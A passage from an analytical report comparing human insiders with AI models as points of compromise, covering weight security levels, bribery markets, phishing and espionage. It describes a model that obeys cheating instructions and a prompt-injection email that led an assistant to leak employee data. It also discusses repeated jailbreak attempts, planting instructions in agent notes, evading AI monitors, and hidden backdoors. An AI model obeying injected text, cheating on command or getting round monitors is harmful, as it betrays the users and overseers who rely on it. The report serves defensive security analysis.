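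Level 1 consists largely of standard precautions such as multifactor authentication. At level 2 the company keeps weights only on its servers and hires outsiders to test its security. The threat model at this level excludes insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to such a system. Level 3 adds a programme against insider threats, and staff must use the weights through software that makes them hard to copy. Level 4 includes confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. At level 5 the company keeps weights on a completely isolated network, except those it needs to serve customers. The number of independent layers of protection rises from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

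The classes are broad. A system that a $20,000 operation can breach and one that withstands everything below $900,000 could both be at level 2, because neither withstands all of class 3. RAND's feasibility scores also cover only a single operation. If a system stopped 90 percent of class 4 operations, a state that made ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

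### What companies claim to withstand

In 2024 RAND thought level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Much of the work since then has aimed to make it achievable. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said the group wanted American laboratories to have the option of level 5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists chip providers, data centre operators and decision-makers from AI laboratories among the task force's more than 50 participants. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

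RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) followed in August with a design for buildings that would run trained models at security level 5. The design includes a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme to reach that level.

The attacker-resources view of security depends on companies being able to afford their defences, and nobody yet knows whether they can afford defences against the strongest states. *After Mythos*, from the American policy institute IAPS, recommends a small pilot project to find out whether advanced security measures are feasible and what they cost.

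Companies' security is currently at about level 3, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*. That level would protect against criminals and insiders but not states. Outsiders struggle to check such estimates because a company cannot responsibly publish all the details of its security.

Anthropic has stated more precisely which attackers its security standard does not cover. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective that March, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. For its more dangerous models, these measures included a security standard called ASL-3. At first, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. In May 2025, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according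 to its revision history (Anthropic, 2026).

A threat model can reasonably exclude some attackers, and publishing the exclusion is better than hiding it. But RAND's class 3 includes a senior member of the research team, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders may be claiming less than level 3. A state can also learn from the exclusion that insiders are the route to take.

In 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry apply protections at roughly RAND's level 4 to models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

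For models that could automate AI research, it again recommends roughly level 4, along with controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects and to log all critical development work, with AI checking the logs for suspicious behaviour. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI development proceeds.

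In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic presents the recommendations as what safety requires, so by its own account anything less is presumably insufficient. Anthropic's argument has some force in the case of theft, because a thief, like a jailbreaker, can switch to another company's model, but it is much weaker when one company is well ahead.

### Whether ordinary software is the likeliest way in

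The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in 2020 that attackers would mostly get into machine learning systems through ordinary insecure software. His essay, reprinted by Schneier on Security as *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, recalls researchers who made a plastic turtle that a classifier recognised as a gun. An attacker who broke into the system could get the same result by swapping the labels "turtle" and "gun". Schneier compares this to cryptography, where spies usually go around the cipher because the surrounding software and people are much weaker. He therefore expects a model that can be stolen through queries to be even easier to steal by hacking the computer that stores it.

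Recent breaches partly support him. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, on the day of Claude Mythos Preview's limited release, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also went through its servers. None of these attackers needed to exploit how a model learns. However, the OpenAI hacker reportedly got information and the April group got use of a model, both less valuable than the weights.

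Expert opinion also supports Schneier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists how attackers might steal training methods. The specialists rated exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised software packages as feasible routes even for class 1 attackers. These ratings do not cover weights, which a company can guard in fewer places. But a small lapse can still lead to a serious breach. According to RAND, the breach at LastPass, a password manager, began on an employee's home computer, through a flaw in media software that the maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

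The copying of Claude is a counterexample to Schneier's prediction, which holds up better for stealing weights than for copying abilities. If Anthropic's account is right, three companies extracted what they wanted through millions of ordinary queries, without breaking into anything. Schneier partly anticipated this when he wrote that attacking a model directly is safer than hacking the network around it, because the attacker uses the system as intended, and that such attacks may scale better than breaking into computers one at a time.

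Publicly known breaches are a biased sample. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The most skilled thieves may use methods that do not appear in any list of incidents.

### Guesses about secretive attackers

The main objection to RAND's upper classes is that nobody outside an intelligence service knows what it would spend to steal a particular model, so the $10 million and $1 billion limits are informed guesses. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about classes 1 to 3 and much less about 4 and 5. Some believed that the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation.

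RAND cites some evidence of scale, such as a 2015 report that put North Korea's spending on hacking at $400 million to $800 million, apparently per year. At that rate, a $1 billion operation would use up its entire hacking budget for 15 months to two and a half years. Such totals show which states could afford a class 5 operation, but not how much any of them would spend on one target.

Looking only at dollar limits can also lead a defender to underestimate a state that has already paid for its tools. Developing a way to take over someone's web browser might cost $500,000, in RAND's example, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little. RAND's upper classes of attacker account for this by adding existing infrastructure to the budget.

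The lower classes of attacker are better supported, and most companies can use them without settling the argument about states. A company that cannot stop one professional with $10,000 has an obvious problem, whatever the strongest intelligence services can do.

### Attackers with AI labour

RAND classifies attackers by how many people and how much time they have, and AI systems can reduce the need for both. Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. If one person with $10,000 could use AI agents to do the work of ten experienced hackers, a company at level 2 would no longer be safe from that person.

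The scale can accommodate this because RAND defines each class by comparison. An attacker moves up to class 3 if its operation is about as capable as ten professionals working for several months, even if software does most of the work. But headcounts and budgets then no longer indicate an attacker's class, and far more people may be able to mount a class 3 attack than when RAND wrote its report. A company that chose level 2 because it had no enemies among organised criminals would have to reconsider.

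AI labour probably helps attackers less in moving from class 3 to class 4 or 5. Those classes also depend on legal protection, the ability to intercept communications, and agents who can enter a building, which a model subscription does not provide. A subscription also does not give an outsider a trusted employee's access, though the outsider could use AI to write a more convincing message to such an employee.

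## What it costs to compromise a person

RAND ranks insiders at the same level as well-known criminal groups because insiders already have access. An attacker without that access can try to get it through an insider.

### Three kinds of insider

Insider risk is the danger that a person with legitimate access to a system will misuse it, or that an attacker will get them to. Some insiders act on their own, for gain or out of a grievance. An engineer might copy files to start a rival company, for example. Others work for an attacker who has bribed them, appealed to their loyalties, or threatened them. An attacker can also trick an employee, who might type their password into a fake login page.

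A volunteer may cost the attacker nothing, but he can't count on finding one when he needs one. To recruit someone, he has to pay a bribe and risk that the person will report the offer. To deceive an employee, he needs a convincing message, and the threat of prison doesn't deter an employee who doesn't know he is helping.

Published figures on insiders often include people who made mistakes. In its 2024 review of data breaches, the American telecoms company Verizon attributed 35 percent to people inside the organisation. But 73 percent of those were errors, such as sending a file to the wrong address, so insiders who meant harm accounted for at most about 9 percent of all breaches (0.35 × 0.27). Verizon attributes a breach that starts with a deceived employee to outsiders, but it also reported that 68 percent of breaches involved someone making an error or being deceived. The share of breaches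 "involving insiders" can therefore be under a tenth or over two thirds, depending on the definition.

### What criminals offer

Criminals advertise for insiders on hidden forums and messaging channels. Check Point's *Cyber Criminals Are Recruiting Insiders in Banks, Telecoms, and Tech*, from an Israeli security company, collects the pay they offer:

| What the buyer wants | Advertised pay |
|---|---|
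| One-time access or specific information (typical range) | $3,000 to $15,000 |
| A telecoms employee who helps hijack phone numbers | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| An insider at a cloud provider | up to $10,000 |
| Customs checks or tampering with shipments | $500 to $5,000 |
| An insider at a Russian tax office | $1,000 a week |

Even $3,000 is about five times the highest average cost of a jailbreak using FAR.AI's method, though the buyer gets something quite different. Telecoms staff are expensive because they can transfer a customer's number to the attacker's phone, which then receives the text messages that banks send to confirm a login.

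*What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders* summarises two years of research by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. It reports that recruiting insiders has become an organised market, in which brokers match buyers with sellers, pay referral bonuses, and hold the money until both sides have delivered. The most valuable insiders are those with the authority to take actions such as approving a payment or restoring a locked account. TrendAI expects demand to grow for employees of AI companies who can quietly extract model weights or training data.

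Nobody knows how big the market is. TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* reports that the security company Flashpoint found about 34 insider posts a day between July 2025 and July 2026, three quarters of them from insiders offering to sell access. The other quarter would be about 3,100 posts a year. BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web* reports that a rival company, NordStellar, found only 25 unique posts seeking insiders in 12 months. The two probably watch different forums and count repeated posts differently. These companies sell security products or services, so they have a reason to make the threat look large.

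### An offer to a journalist

In July 2025 a stranger offered Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, 15 percent of any ransom in exchange for access to his computer. The stranger claimed to recruit for Medusa, a ransomware gang, which steals or locks up an organisation's data and demands payment. Tidy played along on an editor's advice, as he recounts in *'You'll never need to work again'*. The stranger raised the offer to 25 percent, talked of a ransom in the tens of millions, and promised a deposit of half a bitcoin, then about $55,000.

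A commission is a cheap bribe for the attacker, because he pays nothing if the attack fails. It's worth much less to the insider than the amount promised. A quarter of a $20 million ransom is $5 million, but if there were a 10 percent chance that the BBC would be hacked and would pay, the expected value would be $500,000. The insider would also have to trust a criminal to pay him. Only the deposit did not depend on a ransom, and Tidy never received any money.

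After three days Tidy stalled, and the gang changed its method. His phone began receiving requests to approve a login to his BBC account, about one a minute. Attackers who do this hope that the victim will press "accept" by mistake or to make the requests stop. Tidy called the BBC's security team, which cut off all his access as a precaution. He never handed over his login details, and when he stopped answering messages, the stranger deleted the account used to contact him.

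The gang also wrongly assumed that he had high-level access to the BBC's systems, and he doubts that they knew he was a journalist.

### From an advert to the price of a person

The sum a buyer advertises is a poor guide to what would corrupt a particular employee, because the people who answer the advert are the ones most willing to sell. If an employee cares only about money, the bribe has to cover his expected penalty, *q* × *L*, where *q* is the chance that he gets caught and *L* is what he would then lose. If *q* is 20 percent, a call-centre worker who would lose $10,000 in wages should accept $2,000, while an engineer with $3 million of future pay at stake should want $600,000. Real employees also care about things other than money, so some would refuse any sum, and an engineer with a grievance might do it for nothing.

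The attacker also has to find a willing employee, and anyone he approaches may report him. Suppose 2 percent of employees would accept an offer, 18 percent would report it, and the rest would ignore it. If a single report ends the attack, his chance of finding a willing employee before someone reports him is 2/(2 + 18), or 10 percent, even if he can afford every bribe. This risk matters more to an attacker who wants one company's model than to an anonymous gang that writes to hundreds of companies and loses only one target when someone reports it.

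Some bribes have been very small compared with the damage they caused. Tidy mentions a Brazilian IT worker arrested for selling his login details, which police say led to losses of $100 million. According to press reports at the time, he received less than $3,000 in total.

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed customer-service agents to steal customers' data. SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025) reported that the agents worked for overseas contractors and that the theft affected fewer than 1 percent of customers who trade in a given month. The criminals took names, addresses, partial bank account numbers and images of identity documents, which they could use to deceive customers by posing as Coinbase. Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase refused to pay a $20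 million ransom and expected the breach to cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

Coinbase's expected loss was therefore 9 to 20 times what the criminals asked for. The loss is also a poor measure of the agents' price, which depended on what they earned and what they feared losing. A company that gives poorly paid contractors access to valuable records makes those records cheap to steal, however well it pays its own engineers.

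Known bribes, like known breaches in general, are a biased sample, because outsiders are more likely to hear of one when the damage is large or the insider is careless. Adverts are biased differently, because they leave out approaches made in private. TrendAI says that government insiders rarely appear on the forums, and suggests that recruiters may deal with them elsewhere.

### Spies who were not paid

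For more than thirty years, the US Defense Department has studied Americans who spied against their country. Its most detailed public report, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), analyses 209 people using published sources. A familiar list of spies' motives is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces it to the memoir of a former KGB major.

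Money is the most common motive in Herbig's data, but it has become less so:

| Began spying | Money was a motive |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 1979 | 41% |
| 1980 to 1989 | 45% |
| 1990 to 2015 | 28% |

Among the 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later, divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22 percent, followed by grievances and the wish to please someone. Sixty percent volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Among those who were recruited, a foreign intelligence service had approached 60 percent, and family or friends had approached 40 percent.

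Sixty-eight percent of the recent group received no payment, but the share willing to spy for free may be smaller. The authorities caught a quarter of the group before they had passed on anything, and buyers rarely pay someone who has delivered nothing. If none of that quarter were paid, then 57 percent of those who did pass something on (43 of the remaining 75 percentage points) also went unpaid. The recent group also includes more people who leaked to the press or broke export laws. Classic espionage, in which a spy passes secrets to a foreign government, fell from about 95 percent of cases in the earlier groups to 78 percent.

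The figures also change as new cases come to light. An earlier report in the same series had found that 80 percent of spies since 1990 were unpaid, as apparently was everyone since 2000, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2008). Detection may also distort the figures, in an unknown direction. Paid spies might be easier to catch because unexplained money attracts investigators, but a professional intelligence service may pay its best sources and also hide them well.

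The attacker's budget is a poor guide to the risk from insiders who volunteer. A foreign government pays almost nothing for secrets when a disgruntled official walks into its embassy and offers them, but it could not have bought the same secrets on demand. The risk depends mostly on how many people have access and how often one of them turns. If each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning in a given year, a company that gives 1,000 people access to its weights has a 9.5 percent chance that at least one of them will turn that year. With 50 people, the chance is 0.5 percent.

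### Deceiving employees

In phishing, an attacker sends a message that looks trustworthy to get the reader to click a link, open a file or give up a password. Many organisations send their staff imitation phishing emails and immediately show a lesson to anyone who falls for one. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested this practice at a company for 15 months, on more than 14,000 employees during their normal work. The lessons did not make employees more resistant to phishing, and in some cases seemed to make them more susceptible.

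A second large trial, at UC San Diego Health, had a similar result. Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten rounds of simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 staff over eight months and compared staff given different kinds of training with staff given none. Training lowered the share who fell for an email by less than two percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more, as under 2 percent clicked on a link to update their Outlook password but over 30 percent clicked on one about a change in vacation policy.

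*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) found a much better result. At the organisation it followed, susceptibility fell by 52 percent within six to eight months of regular imitation emails with immediate feedback, and averaged 4.2 percent in the last quarter of the year. The paper acknowledges that its design did not fully rule out other explanations. For example, staff may have learned to recognise the tests, which would not protect them against a new kind of attack. The two larger trials are better evidence on whether typical training works, though a more intensive programme might do more.

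Even if training really halved the share of employees who fall for an email, it would often help little. Suppose the share drops from 8.4 to 4.2 percent and the attacker needs to fool only one person. If he writes to 100 people and they respond independently, his chance of success falls from 99.98 to 98.6 percent. If only ten people have the access he wants, it falls from 58 to 35 percent. Training helps most where few people hold the important permissions. New employees need it most, since *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* found that employees in onboarding made up less than 10 percent of the workforce but about 25 percent of the successful attacks. That makes each of them at least about three times as likely to fall for an email as a longer-serving colleague.

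Employees are more useful for reporting attacks. Lain and colleagues gave employees at a large company a way to report suspicious emails, and found that the reports could detect new phishing campaigns quickly without overloading the security staff. The employees kept reporting throughout the study. If an attacker writes to 100 people to find one victim, any of the other 99 can report him, and the company can then reset passwords before he gains much access.

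A company can also require physical security keys, so that an employee who types a password into a fake page has not given the attacker enough to log in. A key is a small device that confirms a login only on the genuine website. In 2018 Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017. This is Google's own claim, and a key doesn't stop an employee from running a malicious program or sending a file to an impostor. But keys stop attackers from getting in with passwords stolen through fake pages, whereas training only makes such attacks succeed slightly less often.

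### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for nearly a year. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software Google uses to train large AI models, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Nobody accused him of taking the weights of a finished model.

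Ding was meanwhile talking to a young Chinese technology company about becoming its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he circulated a document claiming the company needed only to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. While he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge several times, which prosecutors said was meant to make him appear to be at the office.

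He is best classed as an insider who acted for his own gain, though a recruiter may have played a part. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he began stealing while the Chinese company was trying to recruit him. Mint says the job offer came several months after the first copies. No report suggests that anyone bribed or threatened him.

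In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence, but the theft convictions stood. He noted that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

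### Raising the price

Employers have several ways to make insiders harder to corrupt or less useful to an attacker, but the evidence for most of them is thin.

Vetting means checking a person's history, finances and connections before giving them access. It can reject people with obvious problems, but nobody can count the spies it has kept out, and the known failures are serious. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who handled secret codes, spied for about 20 years before his arrest in 1985. People also change after they are vetted, and Herbig treats personal crises as possible triggers for espionage. She found that a growing share of offenders held no security clearance when they began spying. This may be because vetting has made cleared staff safer, or because sensitive information has spread to people who are not vetted.

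Under least privilege, an employer gives each person only the access his job requires. The Coinbase breach offers some evidence that this works. The criminals got no passwords or private keys (the secret codes that control customers' cryptocurrency), presumably because the support agents they bribed could not reach them. Limiting access to files is not enough, though, if an employee can still approve payments or reset accounts, which is the authority TrendAI says criminals most want. Least privilege also protects better against volunteers than against a patient recruiter, because the recruiter can find out who the 50 people with access are and concentrate on them.

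A two-person rule requires a second employee to approve a sensitive action. After Edward Snowden took secret files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, the agency said it would require two people for some work by its system administrators. In the invented example above, an attacker had a 10 percent chance of finding one willing employee before someone reported him. If he needs two and must find the second in the same way, his chance falls to 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent. But the first recruit may know whom to ask. In Herbig's recent group, 40 percent of the recruits came in through family or friends, so the attacker's chance is probably higher than 1 percent. The rule also fails if the second person approves everything without looking. Herbig's summary does not measure how often the rule has stopped a spy.

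Logs show who opened or copied what, but they help only if someone acts on them in time. In Ding's case, nobody stopped the copying for nearly a year. According to his 2024 indictment, he pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Records of the uploads later helped prosecutors convict him.

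Prosecution adds to the *L* in an employee's calculation, but by an amount he can hardly predict. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years, so Ding faced up to 70 on the counts that survived. The standard range for his sentence was zero to six months, and the judge exceeded it because he thought the range understated the seriousness of the theft. Another engineer, Chenguang Gong, pleaded guilty to a single count of stealing trade secrets and got 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice. His files included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. An engineer who expected Ding's sentence and a 50 percent chance of getting caught would weigh about six months in prison, along with the loss of his career, against whatever he hoped to earn from the files. That may not deter someone who hopes to found a company worth millions.

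## People and models compared as points of compromise

Some people argue that a model's vulnerability is no special objection to using it, because attackers can also bribe and deceive staff. Others go further and argue that a company that replaces staff with models has fewer insiders to worry about.

### Who makes the two arguments

OpenAI has made a moderate version of the first argument. In December 2025 it compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack that read like an office email about a restructuring. The email told the assistant that it was fully authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of the tests.

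OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds while strangers lie to him. His employer expects some of the lies to work, so it has software that limits the refunds. OpenAI advises companies to build the same controls around a model that they would place on a person in the same job. It expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but concedes that using one will not always be practical or affordable.

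Ordinary phishing training barely helped staff in the two largest trials, while developers have trained models to resist injected instructions with measurable success. People and models therefore differ less sharply than The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* suggests. The article calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. It argues that people can learn to control the inattention and trust that scams exploit, whereas a model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from an attacker's, and only the developer can fix that.

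Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan object on different grounds in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026). They consider current models "far more gullible than people". If a customer tells a fast-food worker to ignore his previous instructions and empty the till, he will refuse. He has instincts about strangers, remembers who has cheated him, follows workplace procedures, and asks his boss when something feels wrong. Schneier and Raghavan concede that people also fall for elaborate deceptions. For example, in the 1990s and 2000s, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees.

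OpenAI's advice still holds despite this objection, because a company can set a lower refund limit for a more gullible worker. The advice fails when a control works on people but not on models.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, made the second argument in 2024 in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. A system administrator who types commands into a company's servers can hide a theft among those commands. If the administrator can only describe in English what he needs, and a model writes the commands, the company can take away his direct access. Shlegeris calls this trust displacement. Models could also check every command entered by staff who still have direct access, write permissions too detailed for people to bother with, and investigate every alert. He thinks this could drastically reduce the risk of insiders stealing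 large amounts of data, but he is "very unsure" that it would radically reduce security risk overall.

Another post on Redwood Research's blog, *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, gives a reason for doubt. AI agents may work so differently from human researchers that companies will have to build new systems for them or use existing ones in less secure ways.

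Whether the replacement helps depends on how hard the model is to corrupt. In the earlier example, cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 lowered a company's yearly risk from volunteers from 9.5 to 0.5 percent. If a model does the work of the other 950, and *m* is the chance that someone corrupts it that year, the new risk is

1 − 0.995 × (1 − *m*)

This is below 9.5 percent only if *m* is below about 9 percent.

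### Price and fear

The prices of a bribe and a jailbreak are hard to compare directly because the two give the attacker different things. It is more informative to compare what each attack costs to repeat. A bribed clerk will want more money for a second favour, and a colleague will want a separate bribe. A working jailbreak can be reused on every copy of the model for the price of the queries.

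Debts or a grievance against an employer can lead a person to help an attacker, but a model has neither. Sixty percent of the recent spies in Herbig's study volunteered, whereas an attacker who wants a model's help usually has to find a way to compromise it.

The threat of prison raises the bribe a clerk will demand, but it has no effect on a model, so the law has to deter the attacker directly. A clerk facing prison may also testify against the person who paid him, whereas a hijacked agent leaves only a record of the text it received. Blackmail, however, works on people because they have families and secrets. A threatening message may also work on a model, but the attacker has no real hold over it once the conversation ends.

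### An official who forgets every conversation

Suppose an attacker wants an official to approve a forged permit, and can restart the conversation whenever it goes badly. After each restart the official remembers nothing, and nobody else knows that the conversation took place. One approach in 500 would persuade her. In ordinary life she would report him after the first failure, so his chance would be 0.2 percent. With 1,000 restarts it is

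1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 percent

even if he chooses his approaches at random. He would do better by noticing which excuses nearly worked. Once he found a conversation that succeeded, he might be able to repeat it whenever he needed another permit.

The official is no more gullible in the second case than in the first. An attacker who rents access to a model or downloads one has this power over it from the start.

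Researchers can't reset a person and try an attack again, but they can practise on a model that imitates people's choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people in a game where players repeatedly chose between two squares and some choices earned a reward. A second program then practised on the network, learning when to offer rewards so that the player would favour one square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't promote its target by rewarding it more often. When it played against 157 real people, they chose its target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that equal rewards might suggest.

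The stakes were trivial, and steering someone towards a square is much easier than persuading an official to commit a crime. But the program found a weakness by practising in private on a copy, then exploited it in strangers. People also share some of machines' visual weaknesses. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, small changes designed to mislead image classifiers also biased people's choices between nearly identical pictures.

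First attempts best show how much of a model's vulnerability comes from the model itself rather than its situation. Single attacks succeeded about 0.2 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in their developers' tests. In the San Diego phishing trial, between under 2 and over 30 percent of staff clicked, depending on the email. These tests are too different to show that models are safer than staff, and the developers were testing their own products. Still, the results are evidence against applying Schneier and Raghavan's verdict, which predates both models, to the best models of late 2026. In Google DeepMind's test, attackers who had up to 320 tries broke even the most resistant model in a third of scenarios. Much of the best models' remaining weakness therefore comes from attackers being able to keep trying.

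An official knows that a letter from a stranger is not an order from her superior, however the stranger words it, but a model receives both as one stream of text. Schneier and Raghavan say that researchers do not yet know how much of this problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them.

Shlegeris's argument depends on the company's ability to change the model's situation. A spy on the staff has to try to fool the company's monitoring model at work, where a failed attempt may expose him and get him fired before he finds one that works. Shlegeris notes that the spy can practise on public models at home. This is a bigger problem than Shlegeris allows, because an AI company's internal monitor may well be closely related to the product it sells, and attacks often carry over from one model to another. His other suggestion is more robust: a model can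 investigate odd network traffic without seeing any text the suspect wrote, which leaves the suspect no way to send it a jailbreak.

A model's lack of memory can also protect it. Con artists and intelligence officers may spend months winning someone's trust, which is impossible with a model that remembers nothing between tasks. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, a reader proposes AI auditors for treaties, partly because their designers could erase their memory and nobody could recruit them as spies. An agent that keeps notes between tasks loses some of this protection, since an attacker can try to plant instructions in the notes.

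### Conscience

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people and models obey an instruction to cheat. Participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls, and higher reports earned more money. Some asked for the maximum every time. In a second experiment, the agent declared income, and under-reporting it reduced a tax that went to the Red Cross.

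Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. Four models carried out about 60 percent of them in the tax experiment and 95 percent in the dice experiment. The most effective remedy was a flat prohibition on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness had much less effect on three of the models.

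All four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, and developers may have made later ones harder to enlist. The sums were also tiny, at most 60 cents in the dice game, so the human figures may not apply to a clerk offered a large bribe.

Delegation also made the people giving the orders less honest. When participants reported their own rolls, 95 percent were honest. When they could instead turn a dial on a simple program from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. An employer who replaces a clerk with a machine may lose someone who might refuse dishonest orders, and may also become more willing to give them.

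This loss matters most when the employer is corrupt. A clerk who refuses to falsify accounts can also go to the police or a newspaper. A company can give a model a way to report wrongdoing, but the managers who want the accounts falsified can switch that reporting off. Replacing staff with models may therefore reduce theft from a company while making crimes by the company easier.

### Testing and repair

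A developer can test a model with a thousand fake bribes overnight, then deploy a copy identical to the one it tested. An employer can't vet applicants this thoroughly, because people would soon stop applying.

The advantage is large for ordinary weaknesses but small for hidden ones. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could only query the models had difficulty finding the bias.

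After a compromise, an employer can dismiss a corrupt clerk and hire someone with no connection to the first. A developer who finds a flaw in a model can fix every hosted copy at once, which no employer can do for a workforce. But a replacement model may share the flaw if the developer trained it on the same data, and some backdoors survive further training. Restoring an older version helps only if the owner knows when the corruption began.

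### A hundred clerks and a hundred copies

An office has 100 clerks, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of corrupting each of them, independently of the others. The chance that he corrupts at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Suppose an office employs 100 people, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of corrupting each of them, independently of the others. He has about a 63 percent chance of corrupting at least one, but less than a 1 in 10⁷³ chance of corrupting more than half. A second office uses 100 copies of one model, and there is a 1 percent chance that they share a flaw he can exploit. He then gets all of the copies or none, so his chance of compromising at least one and his chance of compromising more than half are both 1 percent.

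Clerks are rarely independent, since they share managers and learn from each other. Suppose that nine offices in ten are entirely honest, while in the tenth each clerk has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. The average is still 1 percent per clerk, but the risks are different:

| Office | At least 1 corrupt | At least 10 corrupt | More than 50 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent clerks | 63% | under 1 in 10 million | practically zero |
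| Clerks in good and bad offices | 10% | 5.5% | practically zero |
| Copies of one model | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In every row, the expected number of corrupt workers is one. An employer should be indifferent between the three offices if it cares only about average losses and loses the same amount to each corrupt worker, but few employers meet both conditions.

If all 100 workers have access to the same secret, one leak is enough to lose it, so copies of one model are far safer than clerks. Clerks are better for counting votes or approving separate small payments, because one corrupt clerk does limited damage, whereas a flaw in the model could change the result of the election or empty the account. Clerks are also better for sensitive actions that need two approvals. The attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting two independent clerks, but a 1 in 100 chance of corrupting two copies of one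 model. A clerk paired with a model is as good as two clerks, provided that the clerk doesn't just approve whatever the model recommends.

The 1 percent chance assumed for the model is low. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and an attacker who is sure to find a flaw has a 100 percent chance in both relevant columns. Copies of a model protect a secret better than independent clerks only if the chance of an exploitable shared flaw is below 63 percent.

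The example also assumes that the attacker can reach every copy and that the flaw works on all of them. An operator can give copies different permissions and keep some from reading outside text, and an attack may work on only some copies because outputs vary randomly. Using models from several companies helps less than it seems to, because attacks carry over from one model to another. An operator who notices the first failure quickly can also switch off the rest.

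### The people behind the model

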